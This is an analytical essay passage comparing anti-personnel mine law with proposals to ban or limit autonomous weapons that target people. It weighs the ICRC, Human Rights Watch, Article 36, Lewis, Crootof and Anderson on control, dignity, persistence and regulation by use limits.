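The sensor requirement is the only one that affects how the weapon matches what it detects against a target profile. States combined it with limits on number and weight and two mechanisms in case the weapon failed. The weapons they exempted are designed to detect armoured vehicles. None of the five instruments makes an exception for a weapon that targets people on the ground if its sensor can distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

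## The case for a ban modelled on the anti-personnel mine ban

The ICRC and Human Rights Watch pressed for the ban on anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and now want states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch helped to found Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 non-governmental groups. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or inherently operate without meaningful human control, and that allows all others only under such control. Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons, takes a similar position. The ICRC calls a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons urgent in *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, a post on its law and policy blog dated 3 December 2026.

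### The argument from control

The fullest version of the argument from mines is in Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020). It starts from the 1997 mine ban treaty, which prohibits victim-activated anti-personnel mines but not command-detonated ones. Canada told Landmine Monitor in 2002 that the soldier who controls a command-detonated mine "assesses the situation and makes a deliberate decision as to detonation". Nobody makes that decision with a victim-activated mine, so Human Rights Watch concludes that human control is an underlying principle of the treaty.

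An autonomous weapon that targets people works the same way, because whoever matches its target profile triggers the strike. If states banned mines because no person decides to strike, they have the same reason to ban these weapons. Better sensors would let them distinguish between people more finely, but a person still would not decide whether to strike.

Human Rights Watch uses "meaningful human control" to mean that the operator understands what the system might identify as a target and has time to deliberate, that the system is predictable and lets a human intervene, and that there are limits on where, for how long and against what it operates. It considers none of these enough alone, but it does not demand that someone approve each shot.

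Human Rights Watch finds the same concern about control in other treaties. In its 2018 *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Bonnie Docherty pointed to the bans on biological and chemical weapons, whose spread soldiers cannot control even though they choose where and when to release them. Docherty also cited the 1907 convention on sea mines, which she described as covering all such mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them.

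That overstates the precedent, because the one-hour limit applied only to unanchored mines. In 1907, states accepted anchored mines that were outside human control, as long as they stayed where they were laid.

Anti-vehicle mines are a bigger difficulty. A lorry sets one off without any human decision, just as a person sets off an anti-personnel mine, yet the 1997 treaty leaves anti-vehicle mines legal. The lack of human control therefore cannot have been the only reason for banning anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch accepts that "no single source constitutes a model response" to autonomous weapons, and it proposes two prohibitions. The first would cover systems that by their nature escape human control, and is based partly on mine law. The second would cover systems that select people by data such as weight, heat or sound, and is based on human dignity. Using the mine ban to argue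 for a ban on targeting people requires a reason to treat people differently from vehicles, and the ICRC has worked out the legal reasons in most detail.

### Why the ICRC draws the line at people

The ICRC's argument starts from the delay between when a user activates an autonomous weapon and when it strikes. The user must judge at activation whether every possible strike will be lawful, so that judgement must still hold when the weapon fires. This is feasible only for targets whose legal status is unlikely to change in the meantime. An enemy tank will probably still be a lawful target twenty minutes later, but an enemy soldier may have surrendered by then.

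A person's legal status can also depend on things that no sensor registers. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base, which would look the same on camera whatever the thief's motive. If the thief wants to sell the weapons for personal gain, the law still protects the thief from attack. If the thief is taking them to help the enemy, the theft is direct participation in hostilities, and soldiers may attack the thief for as long as that participation lasts.

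Surrender is no easier to encode, because it has no single agreed sign. France and Belgium are among the states that regard a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to negotiate. The wounded are even harder to recognise. They may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical care, which could look like an advance to a sensor. The ICRC doubts that a generalised target profile can ever account for these cues, because there is no fixed list of them.

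The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. That risk varies with the mission. It is lower for a drone that strikes a trench ten seconds after activation, when its user has just watched armed men enter, than for one that searches a village for an hour. The ICRC also acknowledges that states disagree about which limits existing law already imposes, and this is one of its reasons for wanting a new treaty.

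Artillery can also hit a soldier who surrenders while the shell is in the air. But the gunner chose that place and moment because of what was known to be there, and can stop firing once an observer reports a surrender. A drone with no link to an operator keeps searching for anything that matches its target profile. That includes a survivor crawling out of a shell hole, unless the software can tell that the person is wounded.

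The ICRC's other reason is that the law already protects people more strictly than objects. States have banned the use against people of bullets that explode inside the body. They have also banned bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body, weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and lasers designed to blind permanently. Armies kept related technology for use against equipment, including anti-materiel lasers and armour-piercing explosive rounds. The ICRC infers that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people need not stop the development of autonomous weapons for other targets.

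These precedents show that states can agree on such a line and abide by it. Most of them, however, ban weapons because the wounds they cause are needlessly cruel, and a drone carrying an ordinary explosive charge wounds no more cruelly than a mortar. The ban on anti-personnel mines is the one on the ICRC's list that comes closest to the objection to autonomous weapons, because it concerns who gets hit. The reasons for that 1997 ban therefore matter more to the argument than the reasons for the others on the list.

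The ICRC wants the new ban to cover autonomous weapons "designed or used" to attack people directly. Including "used" goes further than the Mine Ban Treaty, whose definition depends on design, because a weapon could then fall under the ban through its mission settings alone. The ban would cover the drones in the test near Bakhmut because their user set them to attack people. If their user had set them to attack only vehicles, the ban would not apply, though the ICRC would separately restrict such weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. Under the wider wording, inspectors could no longer settle every case by taking the weapon apart, and in some cases they would need mission data or evidence from the battlefield.

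The ICRC also argues that a ban works best before armies have the weapon, as with blinding lasers, and it says that autonomous weapons are currently used against objects. If the Bakhmut test took place as Kokhanovskyy described it, some of the advantage of an early ban has already been lost.

### People as target profiles

In Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), Richard Moyes distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from those that apply it to a "what". A gunner who fires at a crossroads has judged that the enemy is at that place at that time. The user of a mine or an autonomous drone specifies a kind of thing by its sensor pattern, which Moyes calls a target profile, and leaves the exact place and time open.

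A target profile, the pattern that triggers a weapon, only approximates what the user wants to hit. In Moyes's illustration, an anti-personnel mine responds to anything that presses on it with more than 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine to anything over 150. The minelayer intends to hit enemy soldiers, but children, livestock and cars can also set off the anti-personnel mine. The longer a weapon operates and the more things it encounters, the more likely it is to hit something its user didn't intend to hit.

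Moyes points out that states have already made law about target profiles, though not under that name. When they argued over anti-handling devices and over anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses, they were arguing about whether an anti-vehicle mine's target profile had become too similar to an anti-personnel mine's. On this reading, a ban on target profiles that represent people would extend existing practice from profiles based on weight to those based on heat, shape and movement.

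Moyes's main objection to such profiles is moral. He argues that a weapon that targets people reduces them to a few data points and then kills them as the source of a sensor signal, whether they are soldiers or civilians. He considers three ways of making these weapons acceptable and rejects all of them.

Armies could keep civilians out of the area, as they must around some minefields. Moyes accepts that this might satisfy the rule of distinction, but it would not protect soldiers who are hors de combat, and the machine would still process the people it kills as data points.

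Designers could instead build a profile of enemy combatants only. Moyes doubts that any marker would reliably identify them, because people's status changes and civilians can look or behave like fighters. He also worries about which markers officials might accept. The United States reportedly presumed that men of military age were combatants when it counted the casualties of its drone strikes. Officials who classify casualties by age and sex might also accept a target profile based on them.

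The last proposal is a weapon that holds fire when it recognises something protected, such as an ambulance. The law presumes that people are civilians if there is doubt, but this weapon would spare only those it recognised as protected, so civilians would have to make themselves recognisable to it. A designer could instead make the weapon fire only on positive evidence that someone was a combatant, but it would then depend on the markers that Moyes thinks unreliable.

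In a submission to the United Nations, Article 36 (2024) urged states to think of autonomous weapons as systems or processes, and not as objects with a recognisable set of characteristics like anti-personnel mines. An autonomous weapon's sensor, software and explosive may be on different machines. A ban on profiles of people can cover such a weapon, because the profile is the same wherever the software runs, but it is less simple than a ban on an object that a soldier can pick up.

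### Why states banned anti-personnel mines

Critics can reply that states banned anti-personnel mines because the mines go on killing for decades after a war, whereas a quadcopter flies for minutes. If that was the reason for the ban, the ban is a poor precedent for drones.

The Mine Ban Treaty's preamble supports this objection. The text, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, opens with the parties' determination to end the casualties caused by mines that kill or maim hundreds of people every week, most of them civilians. It then lists obstructed reconstruction, refugees who cannot return home and other severe consequences "for years after emplacement". These descriptions do not fit a weapon whose battery runs out within hours. The treaty's duties to clear mined areas and help survivors also address harm that outlasts a war.

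The preamble ends, however, with the legal principles on which the parties based the ban, including the principle that "a distinction must be made between civilians and combatants". The United States and Britain did not want the preamble to suggest that anti-personnel mines were in principle unable to make that distinction. They lost, Velin (1997) reported in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* after the Oslo conference that adopted the treaty. Their defeat was only partial, since the final text states the principle but does not declare that every anti-personnel mine violates it.

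Austria's first draft was blunter, prohibiting the use of anti-personnel mines because they were "deemed to be excessively injurious and to have indiscriminate effects". Stuart Maslen and Peter Herby, who were in the ICRC's delegation at Oslo, write in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that the phrase was removed because some states objected to the implication that they had been breaking the law by using mines. Its removal is therefore weak evidence that states rejected the reason. But "indiscriminate effects" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the effect on whoever steps on a mine during the battle or on a farmer who steps on it twenty years later.

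The scope of the ban is better evidence than the preamble of what the parties to the Mine Ban Treaty objected to. A government that regarded persistence as the problem would ban all long-lived mines and keep short-lived ones. The United States, which stayed outside the treaty, adopted almost exactly that policy. Heritage Foundation's *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention* describes a US plan to give up all persistent mines after 2010, including anti-vehicle mines, while continuing to develop mines that destroy or deactivate themselves. The treaty's parties instead banned even anti-personnel mines that destroy themselves within hours, and kept anti-vehicle mines that can last for decades.

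At Oslo the American delegation also tried to exempt its anti-tank systems that contain anti-personnel mines. It proposed that an anti-personnel mine lying "near" an anti-tank mine should count as an anti-handling device. One negotiator told Velin that this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". The other delegations refused, and the test for an anti-personnel mine remained whether a person would set it off.

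The mine ban might have exempted self-destructing mines if it had not needed the support of the states with the most mines in the ground. Human Rights Watch's *Self-Destructing Mines Still Pose Significant Risks for Civilians* (2004) argues that such mines may be safer but would still claim new victims and take just as much time and money to clear. It also recalls that countries such as Cambodia and Mozambique, which had only simple, long-lasting mines, would not have considered giving them up while richer countries kept more advanced ones. The lack of an exemption was partly a political bargain, so it does not prove that the negotiators thought a mine that lasts for hours as objectionable as one that lasts for decades.

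The argument from control relies on the exclusion of command-detonated mines, which is also inconclusive. The exclusion fits the idea that human control was decisive, but it fits a concern about persistence just as well, because a child who treads on a command-detonated mine years after an army abandons it will not set it off.

At Oslo, Australia proposed exempting mines whose effects could be limited exclusively to combatants, which raised an issue very close to the present dispute. The conference did not approve the exemption, and Maslen and Herby report that one reason was that nobody believed such mines existed or were under development. Delegates therefore never had to decide whether a mine that could reliably spare civilians would be acceptable. It may be right that the objection holds however good the sensor is, but that claim goes beyond what states decided in 1997.

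Neither explanation accounts for the whole treaty. The long aftermath of mines seems to have made a ban politically urgent, but the rule itself is about a person setting off the weapon. Drones don't stay dangerous for as long as mines, which removes much of the humanitarian case for banning them. Amended Protocol II lets most scattered anti-personnel mines stay live for 30 days, more than 2,000 times as long as a twenty-minute drone flight. Fields and roads would be safer for returning refugees after a war fought with such drones than after one fought with mines, apart from any live warheads on crashed drones.

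The legal case holds up better. A shorter flight leaves less time for circumstances to change, but the ICRC argues that a soldier can become protected within seconds. The drone also searches for people instead of waiting for them as a mine does. Supporters of a ban can add that the death toll from mines is a reason to regulate autonomous weapons sooner. Maslen and Herby drew that lesson in 1998, when they asked whether "appalling levels of civilian death and injury" had to come before states regulated each new weapon.

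The dispute over persistence also continues in mine law. The European Leadership Network's *Why states should remain in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* reports that those who want to leave the treaty call a ban on every type of anti-personnel mine too rigid, arguing that self-destructing mines reduce the danger to civilians.

### A weapon that spares more civilians than a soldier would

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would forbid a drone even if it attacked only combatants, recognised surrender and made fewer mistakes than a frightened conscript with a rifle. Armies would send conscripts instead, and they would kill some civilians whom the drone would have spared.

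The ICRC's legal reasoning depends on the risk of unlawful strikes, so it does not fully answer the objection that a machine might carry a lower risk than a person. If a machine did, the same reasoning would support using it. Whether such a machine is likely is a separate dispute. Supporters of the ban also have an argument that does not depend on error rates.

Maya Brehm makes the case for such a ban in a 2019 policy note for Article 36. She distinguishes targeting the wrong people, such as civilians, from targeting people wrongly. She concedes two possible replies to the first worry, that armies can clear the area or that engineers can improve the technology. Targeting people wrongly concerns how the decision to kill comes about, and it can happen even when the victim is a lawful target.

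On this view, someone who kills must do it for a reason and understand what it means to take a life. The law allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants but does not require it, so a soldier can choose to spare a lawful target. A drone that matches a person to its target profile cannot make that choice. Somebody must also be able to explain to a court or a family why this person died, and a sensor reading above a threshold is a poor explanation. In a statement to the CCW, Article 36 (2021) called machines that target people "blind to human dignity".

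Human Rights Watch takes the principle of dignity from human rights law, beginning with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Weapons treaties give the principle only limited support. The Mine Ban Treaty's preamble cites public conscience and the principles of humanity, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions mentions victims' dignity in connection with their rights and the help that states owe them. Neither treaty states that being killed by a sensor is a special wrong. The dignity argument, which is meant to hold however good sensors become, therefore comes mostly from outside mine law.

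The dignity argument is hard to reconcile with weapons that its supporters would leave legal. Soldiers under an artillery barrage die without anyone considering them as individuals. Article 36 can reply that a person at least decided to strike that place at that moment. But a drone that attacks tanks on its own kills the crew with no such decision. Moyes anticipates this objection by distinguishing profiles meant to identify people from harm to people as an outcome. Classifying the tank and not the crew is a real difference in how the weapon works, but it is hard to see why it should matter much for the crew's dignity.

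The civilians in the example are a more serious problem. They have dignity too, and most of them would presumably rather live than have a human being make the decision that kills them by mistake. Taken alone, the argument from dignity is most persuasive when the drone would kill only slightly fewer civilians than the soldier. If the soldier would kill ten in an operation and the drone nine, one can reasonably hold that keeping the decision in human hands matters more than the one additional death. If the drone would kill only one, that position is much harder to defend.

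Supporters also have a practical answer, which draws more on mine law. Moyes says a flat prohibition on profiling people as targets has "compelling simplicity". If accurate weapons were exempt, each government would certify its own, and the CBU-105's record in Yemen gives little reason to trust such certificates. A drone with excellent software may look exactly like one set to attack everybody when seen from outside. The states that banned anti-personnel mines made a similar choice when they refused to exempt mines that were fenced, guarded or self-destructing, although some of those mines would never have hurt a civilian. They gave up little, since nobody could show them a mine that spared civilians by design. States would give up more by banning the profiling of people as targets if somebody could show them a drone that spared civilians by design, tested on people who were surrendering,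 wounded or merely carrying a spade.

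## The case for limits on use modelled on the 1996 mines protocol

States adopted *Amended Protocol II* in 1996, sixteen months before the Mine Ban Treaty. It lets armies keep using anti-personnel mines if they limit where the mines are laid, how long they stay active and who can enter the mined area. John Lewis's *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, argues that this protocol is a better precedent for autonomous weapons than the Mine Ban Treaty. It is the fullest statement of that view.

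### Why limits and not a ban

Lewis judges rules by their results and holds that the best rule is the one most likely to reduce suffering, chiefly among civilians but also among soldiers. Lewis therefore sets aside the objection based on dignity, which Lewis considers serious but thinks loses much of its force if responsible use of the weapons would reduce harm.

Some uses of autonomous weapons hardly endanger civilians. Lewis imagines a robotic submarine in a stretch of sea far from any civilian. A ban on all autonomous weapons, which campaigners were demanding at the time, would forbid it, while limits on use would allow it. The example is a weaker objection to the narrower ban that the ICRC now wants, because a submarine that hunts warships doesn't target people.

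Lewis also thinks states are more likely to obey limits than a ban. The United States, China, Russia and India refused to join the Mine Ban Treaty, citing military need, but Lewis says the states outside the ban have generally complied with the 1996 protocol. Lewis concedes in a footnote that some states have breached the protocol, and claims only that partial compliance with limits is better than a ban that influential states won't sign.

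The evidence for this is thin. Lewis relies largely on a 2013 book by Alan Bryden, which found "high levels of compliance by members" under both mine treaties. If members of each treaty comply equally well, limits on use have an advantage over a ban only in which states join.

Lewis is largely right about who joins. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) names eight militarily significant states outside the ban: China, India, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists six of the eight as parties to the protocol, along with Israel (*Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*). The exceptions are Iran and North Korea, which have not joined the CCW at all, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories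 CCW* (2025). The ban has attracted more states overall, though, with 162 parties when Watts wrote, compared with 107 for the protocol in March 2025.

This doesn't mean that the big powers would accept limits on autonomous weapons. Lewis notes that several states rejected the 2008 ban on cluster munitions but signalled that they would negotiate limits within the CCW. However, Watts lists cluster munitions among the weapons on which the CCW failed to reach consensus.

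### Lewis's framework

Lewis borrows the protocol's focus on the commander's decision to deploy. In Lewis's view, a commander who gives an autonomous weapon a mission and an area should face the same kind of rule as one who lays mines. In both cases, lawfulness also depends on technical features that a treaty can specify, such as a mine's trigger or a robot's sensor.

Lewis expects autonomous weapons to be even easier to regulate than mines, because armies will probably be able to track them and switch them off remotely. However, armies could not do this with the drones near Bakhmut.

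Under the framework, commanders would consider where the weapon is to be used and what it can do, including the quality of its camera and its ability to assess a person's intentions and behaviour. Lewis suggests that use in densely populated areas should perhaps be illegal outright until the technology improves, and that commanders should keep the weapons away from schools and places of worship. Commanders would also consider whether the enemy wears uniforms, what it does to avoid detection, and how far a person can still supervise the weapon, cancel its decisions or shut it down. Lewis also lists the weather, the strength of the explosive, whether the weapon moves, whether it is for attack or defence, and how likely it is to stray out of its zone.

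A weapon that does badly on one factor has to do better on others. A target-agnostic drone does not assess people, and if it also has no communications link, no one can supervise it. Only where and against whom it is used could then make its use lawful, which in practice means using it only where there are no civilians.

In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, Cook proposes a shorter test with three factors: time, geography and discernment. Lewis does not list time, which is odd because the protocol's most exact limits are time limits.

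The omission points to a wider weakness in Lewis's argument that detailed rules help commanders who cannot tell, during combat, what distinction or proportionality requires. Most of the factors are things to weigh, and the general law already requires commanders to weigh them. The protocol is more useful because it sets numerical limits, such as the failure rates it allows for scattered mines, which apply in all circumstances.

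Watts writes that the CCW's mine rules add very little to what scrupulous respect for the general rule of distinction would already have achieved. This is probably true of the rules on placement, but less true of the failure rates and the duty to keep records, which nobody could work out from the general rule.

### Carrying the limits over to a drone

The protocol may already cover a few drones. Under its definition, a mine must be "placed under, on or near the ground". That could describe a drone that lands beside a road and waits, but is unlikely to describe one that flies around searching for targets. States would have to write new rules for drones that search while flying.

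The 30-day limit on scattered mines would become a limit on flight time. A small quadcopter's battery already imposes a much stricter limit, so the rule would matter mainly for drones that can fly for hours or land and wait. The rule would also need to limit the area searched, because a mine endangers only people who come close to it, whereas a drone that searches a square kilometre for twenty minutes may find everyone there. The time limit should arguably run from the last reconnaissance rather than from launch, because a short flight offers little protection if the user last looked at the area six hours ago.

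The protocol's rules on placement carry over best to autonomous weapons. The ban on treating a town's barracks and fuel depot as one target would become a ban on drawing a single search area around both. Software can keep a drone within a boundary more exactly than artillery can scatter mines, and can exclude a school inside that boundary, as long as the drone's position data is accurate. Trossen, a US Marine engineer officer, notes in the essay *Drone-Delivered Minefields* that Russia and China already jam and falsify satellite positioning signals. A rule on boundaries would therefore need a second rule requiring a drone to stop attacking once it loses its position, just as the 1907 rule required anchored mines to become harmless once they broke loose.

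A geofence is a software boundary that keeps a weapon inside a set area, but unlike the fence around a minefield, it does not keep people out. The protocol requires minefield markings to be visible to anyone about to enter, and its annex prescribes red or orange signs with a reflecting yellow border and the word "mines" in a local language. A farmer crossing a field cannot see the edge of a search area that exists only in a drone's software. Soldiers could post signs or sentries, but not on ground the enemy holds, where they would mostly send the drones.

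The protocol does not require a fence around scattered mines, so a rule copied from it would not require one for short-lived drones.

The protocol also requires warnings unless circumstances do not permit. People who know where a minefield is can avoid it for months. For drones, an army would have to announce a time as well as a place, which would let enemy soldiers know when to stay under cover, so commanders would often conclude that circumstances did not permit a warning. An army might also treat anyone still outdoors after a warning as hostile, although civilians who ignore a warning, or never hear it, are still civilians.

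The equivalent of a minefield map would be a mission log. Armies keep minefield records mainly so that people can avoid the mines and later clear them, but a drone's log would matter more as evidence. The explosion may destroy the drone's mission settings, so a log made at launch could be the only proof of what the user set it to attack. The log could include the boundary, the target profile, the time of activation and the results of the last reconnaissance. Without a communications link to the drone, it could not show what the drone hit.

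Sharing the log would be harder than keeping it. Once active hostilities end, the protocol requires armies to hand over records of mines they laid in areas they no longer control, subject to some security exceptions. Those records have lost much of their military value by then, but a target profile is still useful in the next war, so few armies would willingly show one to a former enemy.

The duty to clear mines would become a duty to recover drones that failed to explode. It would still be needed, because a crashed drone with a live warhead poses much the same danger as a scattered mine. Trossen reports more than 1,900 unexploded scatterable mines in the sector around a single airbase in Kuwait after the Gulf War. The protocol's failure rates could stay the same, but they would have to apply to the warhead, not the flight battery. The requirement that a metal detector can find the weapon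 matters less for a quadcopter, which has metal in its motors and usually comes down in plain view.

Two other parts of the protocol fit drones badly. Its ban on transferring mines to anyone except states and their authorised agencies is hard to apply to a weapon that may consist of an ordinary airframe, a separate explosive and some software. It also defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, so a government could argue that a drone set to attack any person or vehicle falls under the looser rules for anti-vehicle mines. More than a dozen parties, including China, Germany and Israel, might reject that argument, because they have declared that "primarily" is there to clarify that anti-handling devices do not turn anti-vehicle mines into anti-personnel mines. Leaving the word out, as states did in the 1997 mine ban treaty, would be safer.

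### The soldiers it leaves out

The protocol mainly protects civilians, so even if every rule carried over to autonomous weapons, the soldiers most at risk on a front that civilians have left would gain almost nothing. It bans weapons that cause superfluous injury and booby-traps attached to the sick, wounded or dead, but it has no general rule protecting soldiers who are hors de combat from mines. Fencing a minefield properly, for example, does not protect a soldier already lying wounded inside it.

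Lewis's factors are meant to reduce civilian casualties, so they also fail to protect wounded soldiers. This gap matters more for drones, which can seek out the wounded, than for mines, which can't. A smaller search area doesn't protect a wounded soldier inside it, and a time limit would have to be a matter of seconds to help.

States could add a rule that the protocol lacks, such as a ban on sending a second drone into an area until someone has checked what the first one did. This would protect some of the wounded from the second drone, but not a soldier who surrenders to the first, so the ICRC's objection to targeting people would still stand.

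### Rejected before it took effect

Most states gave up on the protocol's approach to anti-personnel mines almost at once. In 1996, the year states adopted the protocol, Canada hosted a conference to start work on a ban, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. If these limits were not good enough for mines, which stay where soldiers put them, it is hard to see why they would be good enough for autonomous weapons that search for targets.

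The dates weaken this objection. The protocol entered into force on 3 December 1998, a year after the ban was signed in Ottawa, and some parties, including China, deferred the self-destruction rules even longer. The states that chose a ban had therefore judged the new limits before they took effect, and had experience only of the looser 1980 rules. Not all of them saw the two treaties as alternatives. Canada ratified the protocol in January 1998, a month after hosting the signing of the ban.

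Defenders of limits can also point out that the protocol still governs anti-vehicle mines, even for parties that have joined the ban, but this only partly supports their case. The general rules on placement, warning, recording and clearance apply to those mines, but the rules on fencing, detectability and failure rates do not, and hand-laid anti-vehicle mines need no self-destruction mechanism. The strictest limits now matter mainly to states that kept their anti-personnel mines.

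Several of those states have armies among the world's largest, which is the best reason to take the protocol seriously. The protocol also continues to bind a government that changes its policy on mines. Trossen writes that the United States revoked an earlier policy on anti-personnel mines in 2025 and restored some authority to use mines, but the country is still a party to the protocol. Trossen's plan for drones that lay mines includes a digital record of every mine and a way to disarm each one remotely, partly to avoid the humanitarian damage that older scatterable mines caused.

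### Who has to take care

*Killer Instinct*, a note in the Texas Law Review, draws the opposite lesson from how states behave. It argues that humanitarian law will not contain autonomous weapons, because that law is built around human actors and states have a history of breaking it. It argues that a new treaty should follow the disarmament model instead.

Limits on use depend on officers to keep the search area small, rely on recent reconnaissance and keep an honest log during a war. Lewis would punish officers who fail to do this. Lewis thinks most people would see a crime, or at least grounds for sanctions, if a commander knowingly sent a weapon with weak targeting software into a city and it killed dozens of civilians.

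Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, is less hopeful and thinks states need new law because they cannot simply apply rules for other weapons to autonomous ones. One reason is that criminal liability requires intent or recklessness. If an autonomous weapon unexpectedly destroys a hospital, it is legally an accident and nobody is guilty. The two positions are compatible, but Lewis's is more relevant to target-agnostic drones, because it would not be unexpected for such a drone to attack a farmer.

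But the protocol is a weaker basis for punishment than Lewis suggests. It expressly requires penal sanctions only for people who breach it and "wilfully kill or cause serious injury to civilians". Israel has declared that it will apply this only to someone who intended to kill or seriously injure a civilian. On that reading, a commander who launches a drone without knowing whom it will encounter would usually escape punishment. Crootof proposes making states strictly liable for the harm their autonomous weapons cause, so that victims would not have to prove what a commander knew or intended.

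Limits on design move the burden to manufacturers, and inspectors can check them in peacetime. When Hungary joined the protocol in January 1998, it said it would gather its remaining anti-personnel mines at a single site to make international inspection easier. This was voluntary. The protocol requires its parties to report annually and consult each other, but it gives no one the right to inspect.

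Inspectors also have less to find with drones because, as an article in War on the Rocks points out, autonomy is a function and not an object like a tank. According to Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, people commonly expect new law to require meaningful human control over force rather than ban a category of weapon.

Some limits would still be physical, and an inspector could check them by measuring how long a drone's battery lasts and testing whether its warhead disarms itself. But the search boundary and the target profile are software, which a soldier can change after the inspection. A ban on targeting people has this problem to the same degree.

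## The case that mines are the wrong comparison because machines can discriminate

Several legal scholars think mine law is the wrong starting point for autonomous weapons, partly because software might eventually be able to tell a soldier from a farmer, something a pressure plate can never do. Some of them hold that the existing law of war is enough, while others want new law because these weapons are so unlike mines.

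### Reacting and targeting

The law professor Anderson (2016), in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, accepts that a land mine is autonomous in a "minimal sense", because it can explode long after a soldier has laid it. But in his account, a mine only reacts to a footfall and does not target anything. A weapon with artificial intelligence takes in information, selects a target and engages it, and it can do this well or badly.

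A mine fails the legal test of distinction because nobody can aim it. With AI weapons, Anderson instead fears that makers will promise more than the software can deliver and that soldiers will rely on it too heavily. Mine law does little to address these problems, because fences, maps and time limits do not show a commander whether recognition software works.

Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, draws the line in nearly the same place. She classes a rifle as inert and a land mine as automated, because the mine responds to a preset trigger. A semi-autonomous weapon still needs a person to pick the specific target, while an autonomous one selects and engages targets by itself, based on conclusions it derives from the information it gathers. She would call a mine autonomous if it used calculations on a tug or a footfall to work out whether a child or a tank had set it off, and exploded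 or held off accordingly.

Crootof concedes that critics could call this line arbitrary, and they would have a point. An anti-vehicle mine that will not detonate under anything lighter than 150 kilograms already distinguishes a child from a tank, without any algorithm. The categories also overlap, because Crootof counts one type of sea mine as an autonomous weapon. This type, which Russia and China had, releases a torpedo when a ship passes, and the torpedo then engages a target unknown to whoever laid the mine.

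Part of the dispute is over how to define an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's definition depends on whether a person intervenes between activation and strike, and with a mine nobody does. Anderson and Crootof's depends on what the machine does in that interval. The ICRC's definition suits a regulator worried about what users cannot know, while Anderson and Crootof's is more useful if the concern is how software selects targets.

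Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in American weapons, still excluded mines when the Pentagon reissued it in 2023. That exclusion does not support the critics, because it shows only that the policy does not apply to mines, not that the Pentagon thinks they lack autonomy. The same list of exclusions includes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", which the directive itself describes as autonomous.

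### What each comparison hides

In her 2018 article, Crootof extends the objection from mines to every familiar comparison. For example, a machine that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is lawful if lawyers treat it as a weapon, because a commander can use it where there are no civilians. But the same machine is unlawful if they treat it as a combatant, because combatants have to make the distinction themselves.

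Both sides of the debate switch between treating autonomous weapons as weapons and treating them as soldiers, and Crootof admits to having done so herself. Campaigners for a ban describe a killer robot that cannot obey the law or show mercy, as if it were a soldier, then cite past weapons bans to show that states can ban it. Their opponents describe a weapon that armies can use lawfully, then praise it for never getting tired or vengeful.

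Calling the machine a weapon obscures its capacity for independent action. Lawyers normally review a weapon before an army fields it and assume it will behave as it did in tests, but a system that responds to its surroundings may behave differently. Crootof would have reviewers test such a system in many simulated and real scenarios, then clear it only for similar conditions.

The comparison with combatants, by contrast, overstates a machine's independence, which is much less than a person's. Its owners can rewrite its software or make it wait for approval, and an enemy may be able to hack it. The comparison also wrongly suggests that armies can control machines as they control soldiers, through training and the threat of punishment. Military training presupposes common sense and a basic morality, which machines lack, and punishment cannot deter them.

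Crootof also considers child soldiers, who act unpredictably and may be too young to form the intent that a war crime requires. States banned their use mainly to protect the children, a reason that doesn't apply to autonomous weapons. Using a child soldier is also a war crime in itself, so an adult is guilty even if the child is not, whereas merely using an autonomous weapon is not a crime.

She thinks animals are the closest match, but there is almost no law on them to borrow. Her footnotes include an example of how learned recognition can go wrong. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, but it used its own diesel tanks for the training. On the battlefield, the dogs could tell the tanks apart but went for the Soviet ones, because they had learned to seek out that smell.

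All these comparisons are also to a single physical object, whereas an autonomous weapon may be a network of sensors, vehicles and software, none of which is a weapon on its own.

Crootof rejects the mine comparison because mines are predictable and she thinks autonomous weapons are inherently less so. This is quite different from hoping that machines will discriminate well. She objects to definitions broad enough to cover both land mines and Skynet, the rogue computer system in the *Terminator* films, because they miss what is new about autonomous weapons. She wants additional law, including standards for testing these weapons. Someone can accept everything she says about mines and still want stricter rules for autonomous weapons than mine law contains.

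### Whether the existing law is enough

States that follow the law of war already review new weapons before using them, and Anderson sees no reason why this process cannot adapt to software. Reviewers could borrow methods from reliability engineering and set acceptable error rates as probabilities. He thinks a new requirement of "meaningful human control" would either repeat what the law already demands or contradict it. He reads the law as concerned with weapons' effects on people, and a rule that required a human decision regardless of the results could forbid the weapon that does less harm.

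Crootof cites Charles Dunlap, who argues that states should hold every weapon to the existing law of war rather than write special rules for each new technology.

Some governments argue along similar lines. When the CCW's parties met in November 2026, Russia said that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies, according to the legal news service Jurist. The United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, which is a somewhat different position, since a government may see gaps in the law and still prefer to fill them with guidance. Most participating governments held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

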